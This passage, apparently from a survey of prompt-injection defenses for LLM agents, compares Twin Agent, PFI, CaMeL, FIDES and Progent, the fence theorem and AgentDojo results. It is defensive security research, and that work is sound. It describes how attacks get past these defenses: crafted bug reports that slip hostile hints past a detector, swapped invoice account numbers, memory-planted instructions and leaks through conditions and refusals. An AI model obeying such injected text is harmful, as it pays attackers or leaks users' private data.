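Hu and colleagues accept more risk to recover the usefulness lost with restricted types. In Twin Agent, one agent reads everything but can't act, and sends short hints in ordinary language to a second agent that can act. For bug fixing, each hint is limited to 100 characters. The design is based on the assumption that an injection must be long to control a modern model. A separate detector also screens every hint, and the second agent's instructions describe hints as untrusted background.

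With the hints, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the same agent without any defense. Jacob and colleagues' typed version fixed 45.0% with the same model, GPT-5.2, though on a different selection of bugs. Hu and colleagues then designed an attack against the hint-based defense. They prepared hostile hints that fit the limit and wrote bug reports telling the first agent to copy them. In a separate test, the agent copied them every time. In full runs, hostile hints got past the detector on 57 of the 232 tasks, and on 11 tasks (4.7%) the second agent carried out the attacker's command. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five further attempts each, so chance played a large part. But an attacker who can file many bug reports can still succeed by chance, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

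*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system, PFI, that normally replaces untrusted data with identifiers that work like Willison's variables. Its untrusted agent may have a few harmless tools, such as web search, but can't use the user's private accounts. When the planner has to follow outside instructions, such as a guide to installing a program, it asks for the text as a "prompt". PFI then shows the user the text, its source and its intended use. If the user approves, the planner reads the full text and treats it as trusted.

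PFI also asks the user for approval before untrusted data enters a sensitive tool call. In the invoice example, the user would see the account number and that it came from an email before the payment went out. The user could then stop the payment, but would only recognize the number as false if they knew the real one or checked it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent and on none against PFI. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might refuse. This means no attack succeeded without an alert, but the test did not measure how many users would have clicked "approve". They also built a version of f-secure by switching off PFI's alerts and its option to request text as a prompt. That version completed 40% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 62% for PFI, so the two features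 seem to help if users make good decisions.

PFI interrupted the user about 1.5 times per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Willison expected people to get tired of such questions and approve everything as fast as possible. To reduce alerts, PFI lets users mark a source as always trusted. A user who marks a supplier's emails this way will get no alert if someone later takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with a new account number.

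## How does a layer that labels every value decide what may happen?

Even if the planner never reads untrusted data, the controller can still send money to an attacker by passing an account number from an email to the bank. To stop that payment, the controller needs a record of where the number came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which attaches such a record, called a label, to every value in a task and checks the labels before each tool call. Christoph Kern, who led Google's work on safe types for the web, co-wrote the paper. Safe types and CaMeL both accept or reject a value based on its origin, without trying to recognize hostile text.

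The CaMeL paper calls its labels capabilities, but unlike the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed, they give no access to a program that holds a labeled value.

### The invoice as a program

CaMeL's planner reads only the user's request, as in Willison's dual-model design, but it writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose the user's request includes the supplier's email address. In simplified form, the program for the invoice could be:

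```
email = get_latest_email(sender="billing@supplier.example")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email, Invoice)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
send_email(recipient="billing@supplier.example", body="We have paid.")
```

The `Invoice` schema requires the quarantined model to return an account number and an amount. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program one operation at a time, and only it can call the tools. An injection in the PDF can therefore change the contents of `bill`, but it can't add a line to the program.

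The split also helps with privacy. Willison points out that the company hosting the planner never receives the user's emails, and that a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own machine.

### What a label contains and how labels combine

A CaMeL label has two parts, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may receive it. The invoice program would produce labels like these:

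| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email address | User's request | Anyone |
| `email` | Mail tool, supplier | User, supplier |
| `bill.account` and `bill.amount` | Quarantined model, `email` | User, supplier |
| "We have paid." | Planner's program | Anyone |

Someone has to decide how to label each tool's output, and the right label can depend on the data. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event. The user and the invitees may read it, but its description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

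The interpreter also needs a rule for values made from other values. If z is computed from x and y, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule as:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is a value's label, and ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of the labels it combines. A result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it, so the join of two sets of readers is their intersection.

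Suppose the planner writes a longer confirmation that quotes the invoice number and the user's bank balance. The invoice number is untrusted, and the user and the supplier may read it. The balance is trusted, and the user and their accountant may read it. The label of the finished message is:

(untrusted, {user, supplier}) ⊔ (trusted, {user, accountant}) = (untrusted, {user})

A policy that requires every recipient to be a permitted reader would stop this message from going to the supplier, whether an injection or an ordinary planning mistake had put the balance in it.

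As a deliberate precaution, the rule gives a language model's whole answer the joined label of everything the model read. The account number in `bill` would still be untrusted even if the quarantined model had ignored the email and made the number up.

### The check before the payment

CaMeL's policies are ordinary Python functions. Before a tool call, the interpreter gives the policy the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and the policy returns a decision with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one from CaMeL's banking tests, which allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A similar policy for payments could be:

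```
def check_send_money(recipient, amount):
    if is_trusted(recipient) or recipient in SUPPLIER_ACCOUNTS:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("This account number is not from the user.")
```

The first two lines of the invoice program run normally because they only read data. On the third line, the interpreter traces `bill.account` to the quarantined model and the email, so `is_trusted` returns false. The policy still allows the payment if the account number is on the user's supplier list. The attacker's number isn't on the list, so the policy refuses the payment before the bank receives the request. The system could also pause here and ask the user to approve the new account.

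Without the supplier list, the policy would also refuse the supplier's real account number, because the label records only where a number came from. When a new supplier isn't on the list, the label lets a user pay it immediately by typing in its account number, whereas a check against the list alone would refuse the payment.

The policy ignores the label on the amount because the user wants the invoice to set the amount. A stricter example in Nikolaou et al. forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. That rule would block payment of every invoice that arrives by email. With the looser rule, an attacker could inflate the bill, so the policy should probably have a spending limit too.

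The planner could avoid the problem by looking up the account number using the supplier's name from the user's request. But if the quarantined model took the name from the email, the join rule would still label the account number untrusted. Even though the list is reliable, the attacker might have chosen which entry to look up.

A refusal at the third line comes after the agent has done two steps of work. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the planner's program before any tool runs. It can determine from the code alone that the payment would use an account number from the quarantined model. It then describes the problem to the planner and requests a new program. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six need facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole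 task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express these rules because they check one call at a time.

### Normal and strict modes

Untrusted data can also influence an action without becoming one of its arguments. Suppose the user types an account number and an amount and asks the agent to pay if the supplier's email says the invoice is overdue:

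```
if ask_quarantined_model("Is the invoice overdue?", email, bool):
    send_money(recipient="55779911", amount=500)
```

In CaMeL's normal mode, the interpreter tracks only the data that goes into each value. Both arguments came from the user, so they are trusted, even though the email decides whether the payment happens. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), the strict mode also propagates control dependencies. The condition's label then carries over to whatever happens inside the branch, so a policy can refuse the payment.

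Private data can leak through a condition in the same way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if the user's balance is above a threshold. The word is not secret, but receiving it tells the outsider that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks this email because the condition depends on the balance. However, Garby and colleagues found other leaks that CaMeL misses, including one through a branch that the program doesn't take.

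They also found a case in which a planner's program removed the protection of the dual-model design. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, they asked the planner to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's text could determine the tool calls even though the planner never read it. Once a program allows this, only the labels and policies can stop an attack.

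The strict mode can also block tasks the user requested. In the overdue invoice example, the user asked for the payment to depend on the email, so a policy that blocks the payment prevents the agent from completing the task.

### FIDES labels the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which a planner calls a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next call. Each message has a label that records whether its data is trusted and who may read it. The model may use anything it has read, so the conversation as a whole also has a label, which is the join of its messages' labels.

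FIDES checks tool calls against two basic policies. One permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to call the tool and the relevant arguments both come from trusted data. The other permits a message only if all its recipients may read its contents. Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a tool that sends data out if it satisfies either policy. The user can then deliberately send a private file to an outsider, but an agent that has read an injection can send data only to people already allowed to read that data.

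If the planner read every result in full, one email from a stranger would make the conversation untrusted and block all later payments. FIDES avoids this by hiding any field whose label would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner might see an email's date, but see a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of its text. Willison's original design would hide the date as well.

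The planner can use hidden text in two ways. It can ask an isolated model a question about the text and store the answer in another variable, or it can inspect the text directly and accept the more restrictive label. In the invoice example, if the planner asks the isolated model for the account number and passes the answer to the bank, the decision to pay is trusted but the account number isn't, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. If the planner inspects the email instead, the policy blocks even a payment to an account number that the user typed in, because the decision now depends on a stranger's text.

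FIDES can make an exception for restricted answers like those in Jacob and colleagues' design. It includes an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no to influence an action while forbidding an untrusted sentence to do so. In Costa and colleagues' example, an agent reads three emails and adds a meeting to the calendar if one of them asks for it. The planner reads only a yes or no from the isolated model. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a yes and write the meeting's details. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a particular run whether an answer allowed in this way was harmless or part of a leak. Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

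Kolluri and colleagues built a later system, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the policies and the label of its own conversation, and it can prompt the user to endorse a hidden text, which makes the text trusted. If an email contains ten tasks that each need approval, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task. But an endorsement covers the entire text. If an invoice contains an attacker's account number, a user who checks only the amount and endorses the invoice also makes that account number trusted. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

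The protection also depends on how people assign the labels. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but nobody who deploys an agent has a complete list of future attacks. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner had access to the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not the descriptions. It classified a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without breaking any policy. But a stranger who sends the user money chooses the amount, so in a real bank account it may not deserve the trusted label.

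### Progent checks calls without labels

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduce, leaves the agent's internal design alone. The model can read every email and choose any tool call. A checker between the agent and its tools then compares the call with a list of rules on tool names and arguments. For the invoice, the rules could be:

```
allow get_latest_email when sender == "billing@supplier.example"
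allow send_money when recipient in SUPPLIER_ACCOUNTS and amount <= 2000
```

Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task, but a rule can also make the checker stop the agent or prompt the user.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The request often doesn't contain enough information, so the model can propose new rules as the agent works. An attacker could exploit this, because the model may have to read a hostile email to write the new rules. Progent first has a model decide whether an update is needed, without showing it the tool's result. The model reads the result and writes new rules only if it has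 decided that an update is needed.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then compares the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old policy P allows and P′ is the new policy, Progent applies the update automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent accepts a rule update without approval only if the new rules don't allow any call that the old rules would have blocked. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. An injection may cause the model to propose permission for a new tool, but Progent will not grant it without that approval.

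The invoice shows a limit of this guarantee. The request to pay this morning's invoice contains no account number, so the first set of rules might allow payments to any account. After reading the invoice, the model might restrict payments to the account number printed there. The solver would accept this update automatically, even if the account belongs to the attacker, because one account is a subset of all accounts. Shi and colleagues' example narrows permissions in the same way, restricting Slack messages to a username that a tool returned. An organization can close this gap with a fixed rule that forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier list, because Progent applies such rules first and the model can't override them.

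Progent would handle an account number the same way whether the user typed it or the model copied it from an email. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a similar checker could enforce stronger rules if it tracked where arguments came from. But they add that a layer with access only to tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned an email into an argument. CaMeL avoids this problem because the planner writes each step as code, and FIDES avoids it by assuming the model used everything it read.

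In exchange, Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, since a developer can route the agent's tool calls through it without rewriting the agent. It checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an injection that makes the agent give the user a false answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

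### Biba's integrity rule and the three designs

Narisetty and colleagues relate these systems to K. J. Biba's 1977 model of integrity. In the version they use, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. An agent that has read a stranger's email therefore drops to the stranger's level and can't authorize a payment. It can rise again only through an endorsement from a trusted source.

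FIDES follows Biba's model closely when its planner inspects a variable, because the whole conversation then becomes untrusted. CaMeL's planner stays trusted because it never sees untrusted data, and the interpreter applies the restriction to individual values instead. In Progent, nothing changes when the LLM reads an untrusted email. Its rules on arguments only approximate Biba's model, by blocking calls that an untrusted LLM should not be able to make.

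| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it trusts | User's request, planner, interpreter, labels and policies | User's request, models, tools, labels and policies | User's request, rule checker, first set of rules and whoever approves new permissions |
| What it tracks | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Trust and permitted readers of each value and of the conversation | Tool names and arguments, but not where the arguments came from |
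| Where the check sits | In the interpreter, before each tool call | In the agent loop, before each tool call | Between the agent and its tools |
| Who writes the policy | People, as Python functions for each tool | People, by assigning general policies to tools | A model for each task, with optional fixed rules from people |

Costa and colleagues treat the models in FIDES as trusted, meaning that they assume an attacker can't alter the models themselves. They still allow that hostile text may manipulate the models' answers.

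Paying an emailed invoice breaks Biba's rule because the amount has to pass from a stranger's email to the bank, so each system needs an exception. CaMeL's policy can ignore the label on the amount, FIDES can apply its trust requirement only to the recipient, and Progent can allow any amount up to a limit. None of these exceptions checks whether the supplier is charging the right price.

CaMeL and FIDES also depend on the label a value first receives, before any labels are joined. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. SCRIPTGARD had the safer default of treating unlabeled data as untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's prompt as one of CaMeL's gaps. If the user pastes the supplier's invoice into the request instead of leaving it in the mailbox, the attacker's account number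 gets the user's label, and `check_send_money` allows the payment.

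## What can be proved about where the boundary sits?

An example like the pasted invoice shows that a design can fail, but proving that a design will never fail, whatever a stranger writes, requires a definition of failure. Under the standard definition in computer security, some agents fail even though they do exactly what their users want.

### Leaks in an agent that is supposed to disclose things

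Noninterference requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on secret data. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the outsider is an attacker who can send emails and read the replies. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her availability. The attacker can send a meeting request too, and the answer depends on Alice's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing what Alice asked. The usual remedy is a declassification policy, which lists what the program may release, but someone has to write one for each task.

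Counting every obeyed injection as a failure doesn't help either. If the attacker writes "send your calendar" instead of requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

In PlanTERS, a framework for proofs about leaks through prompt injection, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secret values that the attacker can tell apart by sending some input. The agent is relatively secure if, for all secrets s₁ and s₂,

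leak_agent(s₁, s₂) ⟹ leak_reference(s₁, s₂)

Alice's assistant passes this test because a genuine meeting request also makes the reference send the calendar. The assistant would fail if it also held a password reset code and an injection made it add the code to its reply, because no email makes the reference send the code. Nobody has to write a release policy, since the plan already determines what the reference may disclose.

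The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets the attacker guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong". The agent still counts as secure even if an injection makes it reveal the whole secret, because for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version that doesn't let the reference's input depend on the secrets, and this version rejects the agent.

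### The fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, so an injection in the email could make it request a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the URL. The reference never fetches anything, so this is a leak.

Dongol's remedy comes from processor design. A processor saves time by running instructions before it has confirmed that they are needed. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to leak data, and a barrier can make the processor wait. The equivalent in an agent is a rule that revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted text.

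The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read and never grants those tools again. This holds for every plan and for any text the model might treat as an instruction. It also satisfies the stricter definition. The theorem has several other conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. A longer injected program could overwrite a variable that the plan later sends.
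- The times at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can read the messages that arrive, in order, but can't time them.
- If the agent runs in an endless loop, the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

The theorem also assumes complete mediation, so it can't show whether a real program has an unguarded route like those auditors found in Linux. The proof treats the monitor as one decision point that handles requests one at a time, but it doesn't seem to require a single enforcement point. Each tool could enforce the fence itself if all of them consulted the same record of whether the agent had read untrusted text, and if the agent updated that record before the text reached the model.

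The fence would prevent the invoice task, because the agent has to read the supplier's email before it can pay. This doesn't violate relative security, because the reference runs under the same monitor and can't pay either, so even a monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by this definition.

### Early, middle and late fences

In another set of examples, the plan raises the fence itself by calling a lock that revokes the tool for sending messages. The three plans contain the same steps in different orders:

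| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing, because the monitor refuses to send it |

The lock works correctly in all three plans. A programmer who wants to protect the secret might well choose the middle position, just before the agent reads the secret, but the agent may already hold other private data when the email arrives. Adding more locks after the first one can't protect the steps between reading the email and reaching the first lock.

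The effect of a usage limit also depends on the order of actions. Suppose the monitor allows one message per run. If the plan sends Alice's message before reading the attacker's email, the monitor blocks any injected message. If the plan reads the email first, the injection can use the one allowed message to send the reset code, and the monitor then blocks Alice's message.

Approving one message has the same weakness, since an injection can make the agent use Alice's approval for a different message first. If she approves the exact text instead, the agent can send only that text. An injection could still make the agent send it early, and an attacker who can see when messages are sent might learn from the timing whether a secret matches the approved text. For the invoice, Alice could approve the exact account and amount, which would let the agent pay after reading the email, but she would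 have to notice if the account number was false.

Designers can also misjudge which read is the first untrusted one. Dongol models SpAIware, a reported attack in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In the model, the fence revokes the image-loading tool when the agent reads a web page and restores it for each new conversation. The agent then loads the attacker's instruction from memory, but the fence doesn't treat that as an untrusted read, so the agent leaks data until the fence covers memory too.

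### Marking, sanitizing and labeling

Dongol assumes that the attacker can choose how the model reacts to text. Spotlighting then fails for every marking that preserves the original text, because for any model that obeys a plain instruction, another possible model obeys the marked version in the same way. A real model may not behave this way, but any proof that spotlighting works has to assume that the model respects the marks.

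A proof that relies on a sanitizer needs a similar assumption. If the sanitizer's output never contains anything the model would treat as an instruction, the agent is secure under every plan and monitor. This condition is hard to establish. Restricting the output to a few permitted values can help, but there is no proof that a model trained to remove instructions from ordinary prose removes them all.

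In the dual-model examples, the quarantined model reads Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, then drafts a reply. Without labels, an injection can make the model quote the notes in its draft, which the planner's program then sends. With labels like CaMeL's, the draft counts as private, so the monitor blocks it. This is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks harmless replies.

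Labels that follow only data still allow leaks through conditions. If the program sends 1 when the quarantined model answers yes and 0 when it answers no, both numbers pass the label check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes. CaMeL's strict mode aims to prevent this, but Dongol didn't model it.

### What a refusal can reveal

Refusing an action can leak information if the attacker learns of the refusal. In another of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An injection makes the agent try the tool, and an error message or public log reveals the setting. The labeled dual-model agent also leaks information if its refusals display the message it tried to send, but not if they name only the tool.

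An agent also learns from refusals. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a protected salary record. The monitor refuses, but the agent can infer from the refusal that the record exists, and may mention this in a later message. Ordinary labels miss the leak because the agent never received any salary data. Chinaei's monitor records the refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked three test attacks that simpler tracking missed, though it may also flag harmless calls.

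Garby and colleagues found a related leak in CaMeL. When an attempt fails, CaMeL retries using ordinary Python code outside its interpreter, where its labels don't apply. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. The labels can miss this leak even when they are correct everywhere inside the interpreter.

### Two secure agents that leak when combined

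The email summarizer needs both its inbox tool and its fetch tool to leak the account number. With only the inbox tool, an injection can reach the model, but the agent can't send anything out. With only the fetch tool, the agent could send data out but never reads the attacker's email. Dongol finds that the agent is relatively secure with either tool alone and leaks with both. Relative security therefore doesn't compose, meaning that proving it for each part doesn't prove it for the whole.

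This is a serious problem for checks that each cover one component. Suppose one developer checks the inbox tool and another checks the fetch tool. Both checks may work as specified and still allow the leak, because the rule that would stop it is that the agent must not fetch a page after reading an email. The fetch tool can't apply this rule without access to a record of what the inbox tool has done.

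The fetch tool could instead use a local rule, such as allowing only a newsletter's address. That would keep the account number out of the request. But an injection could make the agent fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and try a forbidden address otherwise. An attacker who can tell whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

Restricting only the suspicious component can also fail. In one reported attack, a malicious server's tool description contained an instruction for the agent to send Alice's mail to the attacker through a trusted mail server. Revoking the malicious server's tools wouldn't stop this, because the agent doesn't need them to send the mail.

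Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, looked for such failures in five protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. They found 35 problems in the individual specifications and 30 more that appeared only when they modeled protocols working together. No protocol made anyone responsible for enforcing rules across protocols. The 30 failures come from eight models of combined systems, not from attacks on working products, but they show that gaps like the summarizer's missing rule occur outside textbook examples.

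*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a more general proof. If a forbidden ability requires two other abilities at once, and two agents have one each, the agents are safe separately but unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known about this effect. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% had a step that needed more than one earlier ability. This suggests that such combinations are common, but doesn't show how many are dangerous. Spera has a commercial interest in the result, since a provisional patent covers the methods.

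A central monitor has the same weakness if it judges each call separately. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) let an agent share calendar information up to a total limit. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced that to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless test runs.

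Even a complete record of one run isn't always enough to detect a violation. Suppose an assistant may reveal when Alice is free but not why she is busy. It offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable in itself, and only comparing the two runs shows that the private reason influenced the choice. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind, because each run on its own satisfies the rule. They conclude from the published designs of CaMeL and FIDES that this limit applies to both.

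They also asked nine language models to judge the individual actions in 30 trials. Eight models never blocked anything, and one blocked an action in three trials. When shown both runs, eight models flagged all 30 trials and the other flagged 17.

A fence avoids this limit because it allows false alarms, refusing some harmless calls along with harmful ones. Pandey and colleagues also suggest generating the offer from Alice's free and busy times alone, because reasons the model never receives can't influence its choice.

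### Is a deterministic boundary necessary and sufficient?

Bhattarai and Vu argue in a 2026 position paper that secure authorization requires deterministic enforcement outside the model. They also argue that their own architecture, which combines a gate on actions, labels on data and separate privileges, is sufficient for it. They define authorization as preventing actions and data flows that the policy forbids, so a user who is allowed to send email could still send something harmful.

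The argument for necessity rests on a theorem about systems that use only the text to decide what counts as a command. According to the theorem, some hostile text will fool any learned filter with a probability above zero. As stated, this is too strong, because a filter that has learned to treat everything as data can't be fooled, although it is useless. The proof sketch also assumes that attackers can get around learned rules, which is most of what it needs to show. The weaker claim that nobody has a guarantee for a useful learned filter is more convincing. Dongol's result on spotlighting supports this claim, because security there depends on an unproved assumption about the model.

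Anyone who needs a guarantee therefore needs a deterministic boundary, at least with current methods, but that boundary doesn't have to be central. For example, a payment tool that refuses every transfer above $2,000 uses a deterministic check that is entirely local.

The theorem behind the sufficiency claim states that a correct gate through which every action passes will never carry out an action its policy denies. This is true almost by definition. The theorem assumes the hard parts, which are building the gate correctly, covering every route and writing the right policy. Other formal work has similar limits. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an authorization monitor with a verified core, acknowledges that the monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. The monitor can also apply its rules correctly and still use a false address from a compromised directory. *Formal Policy Enforcement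 for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes from its guarantee any unsafe actions that the policy permits. If the invoice policy omits the supplier list, a gate can pay the attacker without violating any of these guarantees.

The policy is hard to write, as one of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules shows. If the most recent input is untrusted, the gate blocks reads of confidential data unless the user confirms them. The rule seems to lapse as soon as a trusted input arrives, even though the hostile text is still in the model's context. Dongol proves that a similar agent leaks. Each day's trusted report restores the agent's tool for sending messages while an attacker's earlier email is still in the context. Bhattarai and Vu's other rules might still stop the leak, but this rule would be safer if it were based on everything in the context, not only the most recent input. Dongol's version restores the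 tools only when the agent starts a new session with an empty context.

### Planner errors, hijacking and agents without a plan

PlanTERS assumes that the plan is correct. If the planner misunderstands Alice and sends her account number to the wrong person, the reference does the same, so the agent still counts as secure.

It also covers only leaks, not hijacking, such as an injection that makes the agent pay an attacker without revealing anything. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses hijacking by requiring that each action serve an authorized goal and that commands come from authenticated sources. Its definitions rely on idealized functions that a real system can only approximate, such as one that identifies which input acted as an instruction.

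PlanTERS doesn't apply to agents without a fixed plan, because there is no reference plan to compare them with. Garby and colleagues cover such agents by proving a form of noninterference for every program in a small language, including those in which a model writes and runs new code. Their guarantee still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. It also returns to the strict definition, so useful exceptions have to be explicit. A program can endorse an untrusted value without making secret data public. If the endorsed value is one of eight email categories, the attacker can influence at most three bits (log₂ 8) of trusted data.

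PlanTERS also excludes tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and it excludes systems with several agents. Relative security doesn't compose even for two tools in one agent, so separate proofs for each agent would probably not cover the group.

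## Do central designs stop more attacks than sanitizers when tested?

Researchers attack working agents to measure how often a real model obeys an injection, which proofs can't show. They most often use AgentDojo, the test environment whose tasks include paying a bill from a text file.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending a coworker a phishing link. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases. In each case, they planted the attacker's instruction in data the agent reads while doing the user's task.

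An attack counts as successful only if it achieves the whole goal. A short program checks this by examining the simulated accounts after the run, for example for money sent to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack the judge too. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Attacks with this goal never succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which often did only one of the two tasks.

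The results depend heavily on the attack's wording. The standard attack asks the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, and addresses the model and the user by name. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases when both names were correct, but in only 23.7% when it called GPT-4o "Claude". A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the agent resisted one particular wording.

Even a crude restriction on tools, the "tool filter" defense, cut attack success to 7.5%. The model uses the user's request to choose the tools it needs before it reads anything else, and loses access to the rest. This worked largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs to send or change something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. An agent asked to pay an emailed invoice would have the same problem,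 because it needs the payment tool, which an attacker could also use.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent against fixed attacks

Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded in CaMeL's own AgentDojo tests with the model o3. That threat model excludes attacks that only change the text the user reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also list a 0% success rate for attacks on GPT-4o with CaMeL. They took this figure from CaMeL's published results because they could not completely reproduce it.

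The FIDES tests are more informative because they separate the planner's design from the policy check. Costa and colleagues paired the 97 user tasks with 36 attacker's goals, again only within the same setting, and averaged the results over five runs with GPT-4o. After they corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand, these were the successful injections:

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
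|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner that reads every tool result | 152 | 0 |
| Planner that can never open hidden values | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES, whose planner may open them | 21 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack even when the planner read all the hostile text. Hiding the text completely from the planner also worked without any checks, but the agent could then do far fewer tasks. FIDES without its checks did about as well as the tool filter, which let 20 injections through in the same tests.

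The policy checks recorded zero successful attacks partly because of how success was defined. Costa and colleagues removed some cases because AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked, which is a fair correction. But they also removed cases in which the attacker got an action the policy allows, such as a Slack message with no link and no private data. The zeros therefore show only that no attack broke the policy, which a correct gate guarantees anyway. The labels also came from AgentDojo's own attacks, as described earlier, so the test did not cover labeling mistakes.

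Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and found that the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. They wrote no rules forbidding particular tools or recipients and simulated a user who approves every request for new permissions. The rate also fell on two models that were already more resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules, but the test assumed that this person would refuse any permission to send money without a restriction on the recipient. This result shows what good rules can do, but the test didn't measure how often people will write them.

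Shi and colleagues excluded two goals that persuade the agent to book a different but genuine hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could change the information without any injection. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring prompt injection, but the false account number on an invoice also requires no injection, so Progent's 1.0% doesn't include that kind of attack.

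*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with its own enforcement system, using the same model and hand-written policies. Neither system let an attack through in two runs of each available suite, so these fixed attacks can't show which is better.

### A sanitizer that also scored zero

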